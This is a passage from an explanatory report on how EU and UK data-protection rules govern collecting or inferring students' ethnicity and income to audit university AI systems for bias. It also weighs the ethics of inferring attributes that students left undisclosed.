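The same regulation widened an existing permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The permission previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems, so a university can rely on it to check software it has bought for bias. The wider permission is already in force, but the requirements for high-risk systems are not.

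The conditions are strict. The university must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record its reasons. It must restrict access to the data, protect them with measures such as replacing names with codes, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends. It must not give other parties access.

That last condition conflicts with third-party holding, because a university that has collected students' ethnicity under this permission cannot send it to an outside auditor. An outside holder would need a different legal basis. Validation studies also have a legal use, because the university must consider other data first. If a study shows that a proxy misses half of the relevant students, the university has a better argument for collecting the real attribute.

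The permission applies to AI systems, so a plain statistical study of grades by ethnicity needs another basis, such as the exception for research. Income is not on the list of sensitive data, which Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* quotes in full, so a university can use income data without meeting these conditions. Under the ordinary rules, it still needs a lawful reason, must tell students how it uses their data, and should collect no more than necessary.

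#### Inferred characteristics

EU law can also treat data as sensitive when they reveal a listed characteristic only indirectly. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* describes a 2022 case in which the EU's highest court treated publishing the names of people's partners as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an analyst who combines surnames and addresses to estimate ethnicity is processing sensitive data, while one who uses transfer credits to estimate income probably is not. A combined label such as "Minorities, low-income" could bring the whole proxy under the stricter rules for sensitive data.

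The Commission considered changing this. A leaked draft of its 2025 proposals would have limited the sensitive category to data that directly reveal a characteristic, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the published version dropped the idea. In Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025), the head of the EU's data-protection board said she was "quite relieved". The published proposal would instead add a permission to use sensitive data to develop and operate AI. In mid-2026, ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) described these data-protection amendments as still under negotiation and moving more slowly than the AI Act changes.

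### UK guidance

In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states that if an organisation profiles people to infer sensitive data, the result counts as sensitive data even when the inference is wrong. An analyst therefore cannot avoid the rules on ethnicity data by arguing that the proxy is inaccurate.

The same postcode can fall under different rules depending on its use. It is ordinary personal data when used to look up a deprivation band and estimate a student's income, but sensitive data when used to estimate the student's ethnicity. When an inference is unintended, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO updates guidance on artificial intelligence and data protection* explains that the classification depends partly on how certain the inference is, and on whether anyone intends to treat the person differently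 because of it.

A condition in UK law allows organisations to use some sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity. The ICO's example is an employer that collects the religious beliefs of a sample of job applicants to check whether software scores their CVs fairly. A university could use the condition to compare an early warning system's results across ethnic groups, but not to make ethnicity an input to the system, because the condition does not cover decisions about particular individuals. Students also have the right to tell the university in writing not to use their data in this way.

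Socioeconomic status is not a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act, so a gap between income groups is not in itself unlawful discrimination. The ICO still advises organisations to consider unfair results for groups outside the Act. *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) notes that the ICO is reviewing this advice after a new data law in 2025, and parts of it may change.

### Inferring what students have not disclosed

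Even when inference is legal, people disagree about whether it is right to label students without asking them. Supporters argue that discrimination is hard to find otherwise. The Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Non-Use* points out that almost all proposed methods for detecting or reducing algorithmic discrimination need the protected attribute. An organisation that neither records nor infers it can truthfully say it has found no unfairness, even if some exists. In the US car-loan case, regulators could not have made a comparison without inferring race.

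One objection to inferring missing answers is that it may override a person's deliberate choice to leave a question blank. People also cannot correct a label they do not know about. The Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* cites a survey in which most Facebook users were uncomfortable being shown content based on sensitive attributes. It also warns that governments can use fields such as country of birth and language to infer who lacks immigration papers, and then detain or deport them. A college that flags students who seem poor but never applied for federal aid creates a similar risk, because some of them may be undocumented.

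In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) also challenge the assumption that enough data and clever enough methods can overcome discrimination. If a university would not change anything after finding a gap, students take on the risks of inference and get nothing in return.

Inferring the attribute is easier to justify in an audit than in decisions about individuals. An audit needs only group results, so the analyst can delete the individual estimates afterwards without any adviser seeing them. An estimate stored in a student's file can affect how staff treat that student for years. Inference is also easier to justify for race, which a college may have no other way to learn, than for income, for which the aid office already holds better data on many students.

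Students who refused to answer are the hardest case. Leaving them out respects their choice but can hide a disadvantaged group, as suggested by the low scores of SAT takers who skipped the question on parental education. A university can report their results as a separate group without guessing anyone's income, so that it would at least notice if they were failing more often than their classmates.
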